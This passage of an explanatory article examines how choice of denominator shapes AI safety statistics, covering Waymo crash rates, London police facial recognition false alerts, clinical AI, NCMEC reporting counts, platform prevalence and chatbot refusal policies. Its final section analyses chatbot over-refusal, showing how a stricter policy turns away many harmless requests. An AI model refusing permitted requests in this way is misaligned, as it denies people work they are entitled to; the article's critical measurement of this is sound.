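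The calculation assumes no deaths, but Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes where a driver was stationary and blameless, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach around April 2027 at 4 million miles a week. With two deaths, it would be about 578 million miles.

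At human drivers' fatality rate, one would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo were exactly as dangerous as the average driver, it would have one death or none over that distance about 20% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them as a separate category.

The benchmark of 1.09 also has problems. It is a national average over all roads, including fast rural ones, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. If the human death rate on the streets where Waymo operates were half as high, the fleet would need 550 million miles without a death. The calculation also assumes that the fleet's driving stays the same, but Waymo pools miles from many software and hardware versions. A long safe record with older software is evidence that the latest release is safe only if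 that release drives at least as well.

Measuring how much safer a fleet is than human drivers is much harder than showing that it is no worse. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. That would take about 42 years at 4 million miles a week, and a safer fleet would need even longer.

Serious injuries provide better evidence than deaths because they are more common. Three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers, is too large a difference to plausibly be chance. It makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't prove it, since a system could avoid most serious crashes and still make a rare mistake that is unusually deadly. Waymo also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when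 it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those simulations test whether the software would avoid fatal mistakes that humans have made, but not whether it would make different ones.

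## Facial recognition and clinical AI: choosing which decisions to count

Miles are an obvious unit of exposure for cars, but software that makes or shapes decisions often has no such unit, because one event can involve several decisions. In live facial recognition, police set up cameras in a busy street, and software compares the faces of people walking past with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts an officer, who compares the two faces and decides whether to stop the person. An analyst can divide the errors by the number of faces, alerts or deployments (sessions at one location), and the results differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

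### One set of false alerts, three rates

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes enough to calculate all three rates. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts, according to the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The Met made 203 deployments in that period and received 2,077 alerts (Jacques, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, 2025). The 2026 column below totals the entries from 6 January to 16 October in the Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The last column comes from the British Transport Police's six-month trial at London railway stations, described in Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

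| | Met, year to September 2025 | Met, January to mid-October 2026 | Railway trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 295 | 18 |
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | 4.65 million | Over 500,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,878 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| Arrests after alerts | 962 | 1,496 | 0 |
| False alerts per million faces | About 3.3 | 3.7 | About 2 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 0.48% | 0.59% | 100% |
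| False alerts per deployment | 1 in 20 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 18 |

The rate per face measures how likely the system is to mistake an ordinary passer-by for someone on the watchlist. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert to judge how far to trust it. The rate per deployment is useful for planning. At the 2026 pace of about seven deployments a week, the Met should expect a false alert every two or three weeks.

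The Met's false alerts rose by 70% between the two periods, even though the second was shorter. The number of false alerts per face scanned rose by only about 10%, which could easily be due to chance, so nearly all the increase came from scanning more people.

The railway trial had the best rate per face and the worst possible rate per alert. This can happen because the rate per alert depends on how many wanted people walk past:

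share of alerts that are false = false alerts per million faces ÷ (false alerts + true alerts per million faces)

The Met had about 3.7 false alerts and 615 true alerts per million faces in 2026. If it moved the same cameras to a place where wanted people were a hundred times rarer, it would get about six true alerts per million and still 3.7 false ones. More than a third of its alerts would then be false, with no change in the software.

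### Which rate each side uses

The Met advertises its false alert rate as 0.0003% of faces scanned. This follows guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, which defines the rate per person passing the cameras. The guidance treats 0.1% as acceptable, which is very lenient for crowds of this size. At that rate, the Met would have had about 4,650 false alerts in 2026, far more than the total number of alerts it received.

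Campaigners have preferred to measure the share of alerts that are false. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, counted 150 false matches among the Met's first 175 matches since 2016, or 86% (the group gives 84.7%, apparently a slip). It notes that Peter Fussey of the University of Essex, who independently assessed the Met's early trials, used a similar method. This measure is a reasonable way to judge whether officers have good grounds to stop someone. The rate has since fallen from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, based on figures in South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

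More recently, Big Brother Watch (2025) has based its argument on arrests, pointing out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. In the year to September 2025, 46% of alerts led to an arrest, rising to 52% in 2026. But an alert can be correct without leading to an arrest. The watchlist also includes people under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders, and officers may stop one of them, find that he is complying and let him go. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, the Met stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach.

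The numerator is smaller if only wrongful stops count as harm. Of the ten people in the Met's 2025 report, officers stopped six, spoke to them for under five minutes and arrested none. That is about two wrongful stops per million faces. A brief stop can still be unpleasant, and Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras misidentified in February 2024, described his as "intimidating" in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The figure can't be updated from the Met's 2026 log, which has no column for people stopped in error.

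The log also shows that the counts of false alerts and faces are both inexact. The Met marked about 50 alerts in 2026 as true but unconfirmed, and left 13 unclassified. Even if all of these were false, the share of false alerts would be under 3%. The number of faces is an estimate. On Wood Green High Road, the Met estimated 31,360 faces in just over five hours in March, but 4,324 in a slightly shorter session in September. Alerts fell only from 22 to 15. The street may have been quieter or the cameras may have had a narrower view, but one false alert would have given a rate per face seven times as high on the second day. The log also contains clerical errors. For one October session in Uxbridge, the Met lists a false alert rate of 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%.

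### How the match threshold changes the count

The software converts each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to each face on the watchlist from 0 to 1. If the best score reaches the match threshold, the officer gets an alert. Otherwise, the system deletes the person's face data immediately.

Suppose three people walk past a camera. Ann isn't wanted but resembles someone on the watchlist, and scores 0.61. Ben is wanted, faces the camera and scores 0.78. Carl is also wanted, but he is wearing a cap and scores 0.62. With a threshold of 0.60, officers get three alerts and one is false. With a threshold of 0.64, they get one alert, for Ben, and false alerts fall to zero. The police have also lost Carl, and their records contain no sign that he was there. (Chatbot developers face a similar trade-off when they decide how readily a model should refuse requests.)

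To measure missed matches, testers have to know who walked past the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, therefore used volunteers when it tested the Met and South Wales Police's software. The 400 volunteers each passed the cameras about ten times, mixed into crowds of more than 130,000 people at five sites, according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*. The software produced seven false positives at a threshold of 0.60. There was one at 0.62 and none at 0.64, as ID Tech reported.

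At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers. A Met statement reproduced by Sims gives 89% for settings of "0.6 or above", but the figure is unlikely to hold at every higher setting, because raising the threshold can only remove matches. If the Met's cameras recognised 89% of the wanted people who passed them in 2026, they missed about 350. If they recognised 80% at 0.64, they missed about 715. The number of false alerts is 17 in both cases.

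The threshold has a large effect on false alerts. Computer Weekly reported the laboratory's estimate that at 0.60 the software would wrongly match one person in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, or one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. At one in 6,000, the 4.65 million faces scanned in 2026 would have produced about 770 false alerts. The Met had 17, even though its watchlist is considerably longer than 10,000. It used 0.64 throughout the year, which probably explains much of the gap, although the software and the conditions may also have changed since the test.

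This makes older comparisons hard to interpret. ID Tech gave the Met's setting as 0.60 at the time of the laboratory's report, but by 2025 it was typically 0.64. Some of the fall in false alerts between those dates may therefore come from the changed setting rather than better software. Across all British forces using the technology, false alerts fell from 28 in 2024 to 13 in 2025 while true alerts rose from 1,408 to 1,898, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. The rise in true alerts shows that the forces did not cut false ones simply by scanning less, but either better software or a stricter threshold combined with more deployments could produce this pattern. The Met deserves credit for publishing its threshold for each deployment, which at least lets readers rule out a change of setting within 2026.

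Counting only false alerts can also make a system look excellent when it misses many of the people it is meant to find. Essex Police use software from a different supplier. Biometric Update reported that Cambridge University researchers found the software's false matches were extremely rare, but that it identified just over half of the people on the watchlist.

Police forces notice missed matches when a higher threshold leaves them with fewer leads. In a separate system that searches stored images, police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the next month. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to say what threshold the system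 now uses, so an outsider who saw its false matches fall could not tell whether the software had improved or the police had raised the threshold.

### Who receives the false alerts

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the Met's 2025 report were Black. Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing". The Met replied that the figure came from a very small sample, that the system was performing as expected, and that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant".

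Ten false alerts is a small sample, but whether chance could explain eight of them involving Black people depends on the share of scanned faces that belonged to Black people. About 13.5% of Londoners identified as Black in the 2021 census. If the crowds had the same mix, eight or more of ten independent false alerts would involve Black people only about four times in a million. The Met doesn't deploy evenly across London, so the share could be higher. At 25%, the probability would be about 1 in 2,400. It would reach the conventional 5% significance threshold only if about half of the faces belonged to Black people.

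The Met may have had another comparison in mind. People trigger false alerts by resembling someone on the watchlist, so if the list contains many Black people, Black passers-by have more potential lookalikes on it. That could produce an imbalance even if the software compared every pair of faces equally well. It would help to explain why Black Londoners were flagged more often, but it wouldn't reduce their risk of a false alert. Calculating that risk requires an estimate of how many people of each ethnicity walked past, and the 2026 log has no ethnicity column for either faces or false alerts.

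The laboratory's test found no false positives at 0.64, but it was too small to rule out demographic bias at that setting. If one group's risk is ten times another's and both are tiny, a test of this size can easily find no false positives in either group. ID Tech's conclusion that the higher setting completely removed the possibility of demographic bias therefore does not follow. At 0.60, all seven false positives involved people from ethnic minorities. At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives became more common and the excess among Black people was statistically significant, Biometric Update reported. The Met has since scanned millions of faces, mostly at 0.64, and has had enough false alerts for a difference between groups to show.

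### Clinical AI: three possible denominators

The Met can at least estimate how many faces its software has checked, but in many other uses of AI, nobody knows the number of decisions. Santoro gives hiring as an example. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but that figure doesn't measure how many hiring decisions AI shaped, and neither employers nor vendors have to report that number.

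Santoro considers healthcare the hardest case because AI affects a patient's care at several levels at once. He proposes three possible denominators. The first is model inferences, which are all outputs from an AI system, such as risk scores, whether or not a clinician sees them. The second is AI-assisted decisions, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The third is patient encounters during which any AI system was active, however minor its role.

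A hypothetical hospital uses AI to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software recalculates each patient's risk at regular intervals and recommends action when the risk is high. After the first quarter, the supplier makes it recalculate four times as often, and the hospital raises the alarm threshold because nurses are tired of false alarms.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Change |
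|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events linked to the AI | 40 | 50 | +25% |
| Model inferences | 4 million | 16 million | +300% |
| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 10,000 | −50% |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
| Events per million inferences | 10 | 3.1 | −69% |
| Events per 1,000 decisions | 2 | 5 | +150% |
| Events per 1,000 encounters | 4 | 5 | +25% |

The supplier could truthfully report a 69% fall in adverse events per inference, although the extra calculations did not benefit patients. The rate per decision rose mainly because the hospital's new threshold halved the number of recommendations. The rate per encounter is the most informative here because the number of patients stayed the same, but it is easy to dilute with low-risk encounters. If the hospital introduced an AI note-taking tool in its outpatient clinics and added 40,000 such encounters, the rate would fall from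 5 to about 1 per 1,000.

The numerator also has to match the denominator. If the software gives a septic patient a low score and issues no alert, the clinician has no recommendation to respond to. Some of the 50 events may be of this kind, and a strict rate per AI-assisted decision would exclude them, just as the police log excludes wanted people whom the cameras missed. A hospital could then lower its reported rate by raising its alarm threshold, because bad recommendations would become missed alerts, which the rate doesn't count. Counting events per inference or per encounter would include those failures, provided someone recognised them.

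Each denominator also has a practical problem. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of inferences, and no one can trace from current health records which ones contributed to an outcome. Most electronic records don't flag AI-assisted decisions either, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. Encounters are the easiest to estimate but the crudest measure. Santoro also says each choice of denominator implies a different view of who is responsible, presumably because a rate per inference draws attention to the developer, while a rate per encounter draws it to the hospital.

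Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. One group could bear most of the risk from the Met's false alerts, and the low overall rate of three or four per million faces would not show it.

### What US device reports can and cannot show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database, MAUDE, of adverse events involving medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities must report certain events to it. Researchers who examined 691 AI devices cleared by the FDA found 489 reported events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Only 36 of the devices, about 5%, had any reports.

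The other 655 devices were not necessarily safe. Hospitals may hardly use some of them, and a radiologist who trusts software that overlooks a tumour may never learn of the error. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices from the full set, mostly because of software faults, so at least four had a recall but no adverse-event report, which suggests that reports miss some problems.

A separate analysis of about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023 concluded that the reporting system was insufficient to assess their safety and effectiveness. Reports can have nearly 150 fields, and StarFish Medical, a device design company, notes that filers don't always fill them all in. The reports can still alert the FDA to a rare fault that no clinical trial was large enough to find.

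The FDA warns that MAUDE reports alone are not enough to determine how often an event occurs, whether its rate is changing or how one device compares with another. Its reasons include underreporting, unverified claims about cause and missing data on how often people use each device.

### Why a rate does not establish cause

Even if the invented hospital solved all of these problems, logged every decision and found every adverse event, it still wouldn't know whether the AI caused the harm. Santoro points out that a rate for AI-assisted decisions includes some bad outcomes that followed the AI's advice but would have happened without it. To find out how many, the hospital would have to compare its patients with similar patients treated without AI.

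Comparing decisions made with and without AI in the same hospital could easily give the wrong answer, because clinicians tend to use a warning system on their sickest patients. Suppose all 50 events in the second quarter followed AI-assisted decisions, and clinicians also made 10,000 comparable decisions without AI.

| | Events with AI | Events without AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 48 in 8,000 (6 per 1,000) | 16 in 2,000 (8 per 1,000) |
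| Low-risk patients | 2 in 2,000 (1 per 1,000) | 12 in 8,000 (1.5 per 1,000) |
| All patients | 50 in 10,000 (5 per 1,000) | 28 in 10,000 (2.8 per 1,000) |

Overall, decisions made with AI have nearly twice the rate of adverse events of those made without it. Within each risk group, though, the rate is lower with AI. The overall rates mislead because 80% of the AI-assisted decisions concern high-risk patients, compared with 20% of the unassisted decisions.

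The same effect can make the tool look safer when it hasn't improved, much as moving driverless taxis from San Francisco to Phoenix would. If the hospital extends the tool to another 10,000 decisions about low-risk patients, it should expect only ten more events, and the rate would fall from 5 to 3 per 1,000 decisions with no change in the software.

Separating patients by risk helps only if the hospital measures risk well. Clinicians may turn to the AI when a patient worries them for reasons the records don't capture, and the patients treated with AI would then be sicker than their recorded risk indicates. The most reliable solution is to randomly choose which wards or patients get the tool first and compare outcomes before everyone has it.

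## Platform moderation: reports filed, content removed and prevalence

Online platforms publish counts of harmful material that run to millions a year. These counts depend heavily on how hard each company looks, because a platform can record only what its software or its users find.

### Why reports of child exploitation fell after 2023

US law requires online platforms to report child sexual exploitation once they know about it, but it doesn't require them to search for it. Platforms file these reports through the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes cases to police. The 2025 figures below come from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Those for earlier years come from *Ending the Scourge*, Senate testimony by NCMEC's president (DeLaune, 2025).

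| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 36.2 million | 20.5 million | 21.3 million |
| Reports of adults enticing children online | 186,000 | 546,000 | 1.4 million |
| Reports tagged "Generative AI" | 4,700 | 67,000 | 1.5 million |

Reports to NCMEC fell by 15.7 million in 2024, or 43%. More than half of that fall came from a change in what counts as one report. In March 2024, Meta began to bundle related incidents, so if thousands of people shared the same viral image, it could file one report listing every incident. No other company used bundling. When NCMEC counted the bundled incidents separately, the 2024 total was 29.2 million incidents. Bundling therefore accounts for 8.7 million of the fall, even though the bundled incidents were still reported.

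That leaves a fall of 7 million incidents, or 19%. DeLaune gives three causes. The smallest is that Meta stopped reporting a handful of images that broke its own rules but did not meet the legal definition of abuse material, cutting up to 200,000 reports. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss also each filed about 20% fewer reports than in 2023, and NCMEC could not explain why.

NCMEC considers encryption the most likely main cause of the drop. Between December 2023 and the summer of 2024, Facebook made end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger, so only the people in a conversation can read it and Facebook can't scan it. Facebook reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents in 2024, even after NCMEC adjusted for bundling and for the images that Meta had stopped reporting. In terms of the formula, encryption reduced logging coverage.

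The size and timing of the fall fit this explanation, but nobody has measured the effect of encryption directly. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* shows that abuse-material reports referred to identified countries fell by about 24% between the first and second halves of 2024, as Facebook completed the change. Part of that fall probably came from bundling, because the first half included two months before bundling began. Facebook told the NZ Herald that bundling duplicates "contributed significantly" to the drop, which is true of total reports but doesn't explain the 6.9 million incidents still missing after NCMEC undid the bundling.

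DeLaune told senators that the decline "does not mean fewer crimes are occurring". The reports don't show that crimes continued at the same rate either, because a company that can't read messages has no evidence of what people send. NCMEC also has a position in this dispute, since it opposes end-to-end encryption on platforms that have no other way to detect abuse. NCMEC's *Data Insights* (2025) is more cautious, warning that the figures represent only a level of reporting, not how common a crime is or how many children suffer it.

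### What the small rise in 2025 hides

The total rose by about 4% in 2025, but it appears to include nearly 1.1 million reports that Amazon later withdrew as false alarms. Without them, the 2025 total would be about 20.3 million, roughly 1% lower than in 2024.

Other changes affect the comparison. Bundling covered all of 2025 but only ten months of 2024. Meta (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had also widened its scanning of Instagram in mid-2025 and accidentally sent many duplicate reports, but its letter doesn't give the number. Just over 300 companies filed reports that year. Meta filed nearly 11 million, about half of the total, so one engineering decision at Meta can change the national figure.

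The REPORT Act, passed in May 2024, pushed the count up by requiring platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement for the first time. Platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which calls the new figure "a more realistic reflection" of the problem. NCMEC does not suggest that trafficking itself grew twelvefold. The law's effect on enticement reports is less clear. They more than doubled in 2025, but NCMEC's referrals of such cases had fallen by about 9% in the second half of 2024, just after the law passed.

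Counts can change again after NCMEC receives the reports. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC created a new category for reports of less urgent sexual conversations, so that they would no longer go directly to the police task forces that investigate such crimes. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was still sending them there. Fixing the error cut the task forces' intake of reports without abuse images by about 45%, although the platforms had not changed what they filed.

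### The surge in reports tagged "Generative AI"

NCMEC (2025) announced in September 2025 that reports of child exploitation related to generative AI had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The *New York Times* had already published a slightly higher figure, 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet.

Most of those reports did not involve AI-generated images. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that NCMEC's form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which companies tick for different reasons. One company might tick it for an image a model produced, and another for a text request a model refused. Amazon ticked it for about 380,000 reports in six months, 78% of the newspaper's total, because it was scanning data it planned to use to train AI models.

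Amazon collected images and videos from the public web and compared them with a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It set a loose threshold for a match so as not to miss anything, and it sent the matches to NCMEC before people had checked them. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

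Amazon (2026) later told senators that its software had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025 and that human reviewers, in that check, had confirmed 4,376 of them as abuse material. The company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports (99.6%), which were about harmless files. Amazon's scanning had produced almost three quarters of the year's 1.5 million AI-tagged reports.

Outsiders could not have worked this out from the count. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, and that it had learned about the false matches only a week before her letter. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not have enough detail to act on.

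Even without Amazon, AI-related reports seem to have increased considerably. NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people using AI to create or alter abuse material, trying to do so, or possessing the results. The most comparable figure for 2024 is about 36,000, which is that year's 67,000 tagged reports minus the 30,759 filed by Amazon's AI division, assuming it tagged them all. Pfefferkorn had concluded in January 2026 that AI-generated material had never increased massively. NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, weakens that conclusion, although only about 7,000 of the reports concerned people known to have generated or possessed such material. The rest of the increase could come from more abuse, more scanning by AI companies, or both. A further 133,000 reports contained too little information for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI.

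The next published figure may well fall sharply. Amazon says it has greatly reduced its false matches. If it files only a few thousand reports in 2026 and every other company files as many as before, the number of AI-tagged reports will drop from 1.5 million to about 400,000, a fall of more than 70%. Other companies have changed their practices too. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes NCMEC as saying that the platforms it had criticised have "significantly" improved their reporting. These counts can also affect judgements about AI in general, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses AI companies' moderation figures in an index that adjusts incidents for usage.

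### How prevalence differs from removals

Social media companies also publish how many posts they remove. This number can fall because users make fewer harmful posts or because the company catches a smaller share of them. Measuring prevalence avoids this ambiguity. Platforms randomly sample views, meaning occasions when a post appeared on someone's screen, and calculate the share in which the post broke the rules.

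In the following invented example, a platform gets 20 billion views a month. For simplicity, nobody sees the posts it removes, and every harmful post that stays up gets 50 views.

| | Starting month | Platform enforces less | Users post less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 1 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Share removed | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Posts removed | 800,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
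| Posts left up | 200,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Views of harmful posts | 10 million | 30 million | 5 million |
| Prevalence | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.025% |

Removals halve in both of the later scenarios, but prevalence triples when the platform enforces less and halves when users post less harmful content. Prevalence correctly tracks users' exposure to harm because reviewers sample from everything people saw, including posts that no user reported and no software flagged.

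Measuring prevalence takes a lot of work because violations are a tiny share of views. If the true prevalence is 0.065%, a simple random sample would need about a million views to estimate it to within 0.005 percentage points with 95% confidence. Companies can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts that their software rates as risky and then giving those posts less weight in the average.

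### Meta's figures before and after January 2025

In January 2025, Meta deliberately reduced its enforcement. Joel Kaplan, its head of global policy, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that one or two of every ten removals may have been errors. Meta's software would keep searching for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but the company would wait for a user to report milder ones before acting. It also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct.

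The removal figures below come from a May 2025 analysis by *Wired*, and the other figures from Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025.

| | October to December 2024 | January to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed from Facebook and Instagram | Almost 2.4 billion | About 1.6 billion |
| Mistaken enforcement in the US | | About 50% lower |
| Prevalence of bullying on Facebook | 0.06% to 0.07% | 0.07% to 0.08% |
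| Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | 0.06% to 0.07% | About 0.09% |

Removals fell by a third, but the prevalence of bullying rose by roughly 15% and that of graphic content by nearly 40%. Someone who judged the platforms by removals alone would have thought they had become cleaner. Both prevalence rates remained below one view in a thousand, and Meta described the increases as small. It attributed the rise in bullying to a burst of such posts in March, and the rise in graphic content partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes. A single quarter's figures aren't enough to separate these causes, but they do show that removals and prevalence can move in opposite directions on a real platform.

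The fall in mistakes also has to be measured against the number of removals. If the same share of removals had been mistaken, cutting removals by a third would have cut mistakes by a third. Meta reported a larger reduction in mistakes, which suggests that its accuracy also improved, although that figure covers only the United States, while the removals figure is global.

Prevalence figures remain comparable after a company cuts enforcement but not after it changes its rules, because reviewers compare each post with the policy in force at the time. When Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, some posts that had counted as violations no longer did, so the prevalence of hateful conduct could fall even if users saw the same posts. To compare the two periods, Meta would have to apply one version of the rules to samples from both. Companies also can't sample messages they can't read, so a low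 prevalence on Facebook is not evidence that abuse is rare in encrypted Messenger chats.

### Few harmful views, many affected users

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later consulted for Instagram, argues that prevalence makes serious harm look negligible. He told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that about 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 in an internal survey had reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days.

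Thirty-three US states made a similar argument when they sued Meta in October 2023. Meta had estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. The states' complaint contrasted this with the internal survey from the same year, in which 28.3% of users said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram in the past week and 8.1% said they had been its target.

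The two bullying figures may be compatible. If a share p of views is harmful and those views fall on users at random, a user who sees n posts in a week has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^n of seeing at least one harmful post. With p at 0.055%, a user who sees about 600 posts a week, or 86 a day, has a 28% chance of seeing at least one.

Harmful views probably cluster among some users, and prevalence doesn't measure how much. Among a million users who each see 600 posts a week, a prevalence of 0.055% means 330,000 harmful views. If those views were spread at random, about 280,000 users would see at least one. If they all went to the same 50,000 users, each of those users would see six or seven a week. Prevalence is the same in both cases, but a parent would want to know which is closer to the truth.

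Meta replied to Béjar that these were "user perception surveys" and that it had used them to design features such as warnings on hurtful comments. Survey answers can differ from actual rule violations because a teenager may feel bullied by a post that breaks no rule, and people can misremember whether something happened this week or last month. But Meta's measure can also miss harm. Unwanted advances often arrive in private messages, which a sample of post views would miss, and a remark that looks harmless to a reviewer may be cruel to the person who understands the reference. A platform could narrow the gap between the two measures by randomly sampling consenting users instead of views and having reviewers check everything each of them saw in a week.

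### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Many organisations can't afford to have people review enough randomly chosen items, so they run software on all of them and report the share it flags. That share includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. Correcting it requires the detector's sensitivity and also its specificity, which is the share of harmless items that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate is made up of correct flags and false ones:

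observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity flags 1.00% of conversations on a chatbot service as harmful. The true rate of harmful conversations is (0.010 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.63%. About half of the flags are false alarms because harmful conversations are rare.

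Now suppose that users start to phrase harmful requests in ways that the detector doesn't recognise, and its sensitivity drops to 50%. The observed rate falls by 19%, to 0.81%, although the true rate is still 0.63%. An analyst who applies the correction formula with the old sensitivity of 80% will get 0.39%, an even larger apparent improvement of 38%. A company therefore has to keep retesting its detector on recent examples, including harmful ones that the detector missed.

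Errors in specificity can matter even more when harm is rare. With the same observed rate of 1.00% and a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 99.9% would mean a true rate of 1.13%, while a specificity of 99.0% would mean there was no harm and every flag was false. The formula can also give a negative rate, which means the assumed specificity is too low or chance has distorted a small sample. Human reviewers make errors too. If the reviewers who estimate prevalence wrongly mark one harmless view in 2,000 as harmful, they add 0.05 percentage points to the result, which is most of a figure like Meta's 0.07%.

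Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, its software wrongly flagged only 0.055% of the harmless ones, a specificity of about 99.945%. Yet only one flag in 250 was correct, because confirmed abuse material made up about two items in every million. To estimate a rate this low with the formula, Amazon would have needed to know its specificity to within about one part in a million. Having people check every flag was more practical, but it removed only the false alarms and could not find material the software had missed. Even a random sample of a million unflagged items might contain none of that material.

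## Refusals and restricted access: fewer harmful answers because there are fewer answers

A chatbot that refuses more requests will usually give fewer harmful answers, even if it is no better at recognising which requests are harmful. A chatbot that refused everything would never give a harmful answer, but it would also be useless. A company that counts only harmful answers won't notice over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests.

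### Two refusal policies

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests a month, 20,000 of them harmful. The company uses Policy A for a month and then switches to Policy B.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests refused | 90% | 95% |
| Share of harmless requests refused | 1% | 15% |
| Harmful answers | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests refused | 9,800 | 147,000 |
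| Harmful answers per million answers | 2,057 | 1,199 |
| Share of refusals that were mistaken | 35% | 89% |
| d-prime | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The number of harmful answers halves, and the rate of harmful answers per answer given falls by 42%. Neither measure shows that the company turns away about 137 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it avoids.

The last row, d-prime, shows that Policy B is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The measure is based on a model in which the chatbot gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. D-prime is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores in each group are. At 0 the scores don't separate the groups at all, and at 3.6 the groups barely overlap. Lowering the threshold makes the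 chatbot refuse more requests of both kinds but leaves d-prime unchanged, just as changing the match threshold in facial recognition doesn't improve the software.

An analyst can calculate d-prime from the two refusal rates:

d-prime = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The formula gives 1.28 − (−2.33) = 3.61 for Policy A and 1.64 − (−1.04) = 2.68 for Policy B.

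If the company had kept Policy A's d-prime and lowered the threshold until the chatbot refused 95% of harmful requests, the chatbot would have refused about 2.5% of harmless ones, or roughly 24,000 requests instead of 147,000. Greater caution therefore explains only about a tenth of the extra mistaken refusals, and worse judgement explains the rest. A company might reasonably accept many mistaken refusals if a single harmful answer could help someone build a weapon, but it would still be better off with the same protection and about a sixth as many mistaken refusals.

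The formula assumes that both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and a real chatbot may not have a single suspicion score. The value also depends on how difficult the requests are. It is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same requests.

To tell better judgement from broader refusal, the company has to review the requests it refused as well as those it answered. If reviewers label a random sample of 10,000 requests from each month, they should find about 20 harmful answers under Policy A and 10 under Policy B, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. They should also find about 98 mistaken refusals under Policy A and 1,470 under Policy B, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The rise in mistaken refusals is therefore much easier to detect than the fall in harmful answers, provided the company keeps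 a record of the requests it refused.

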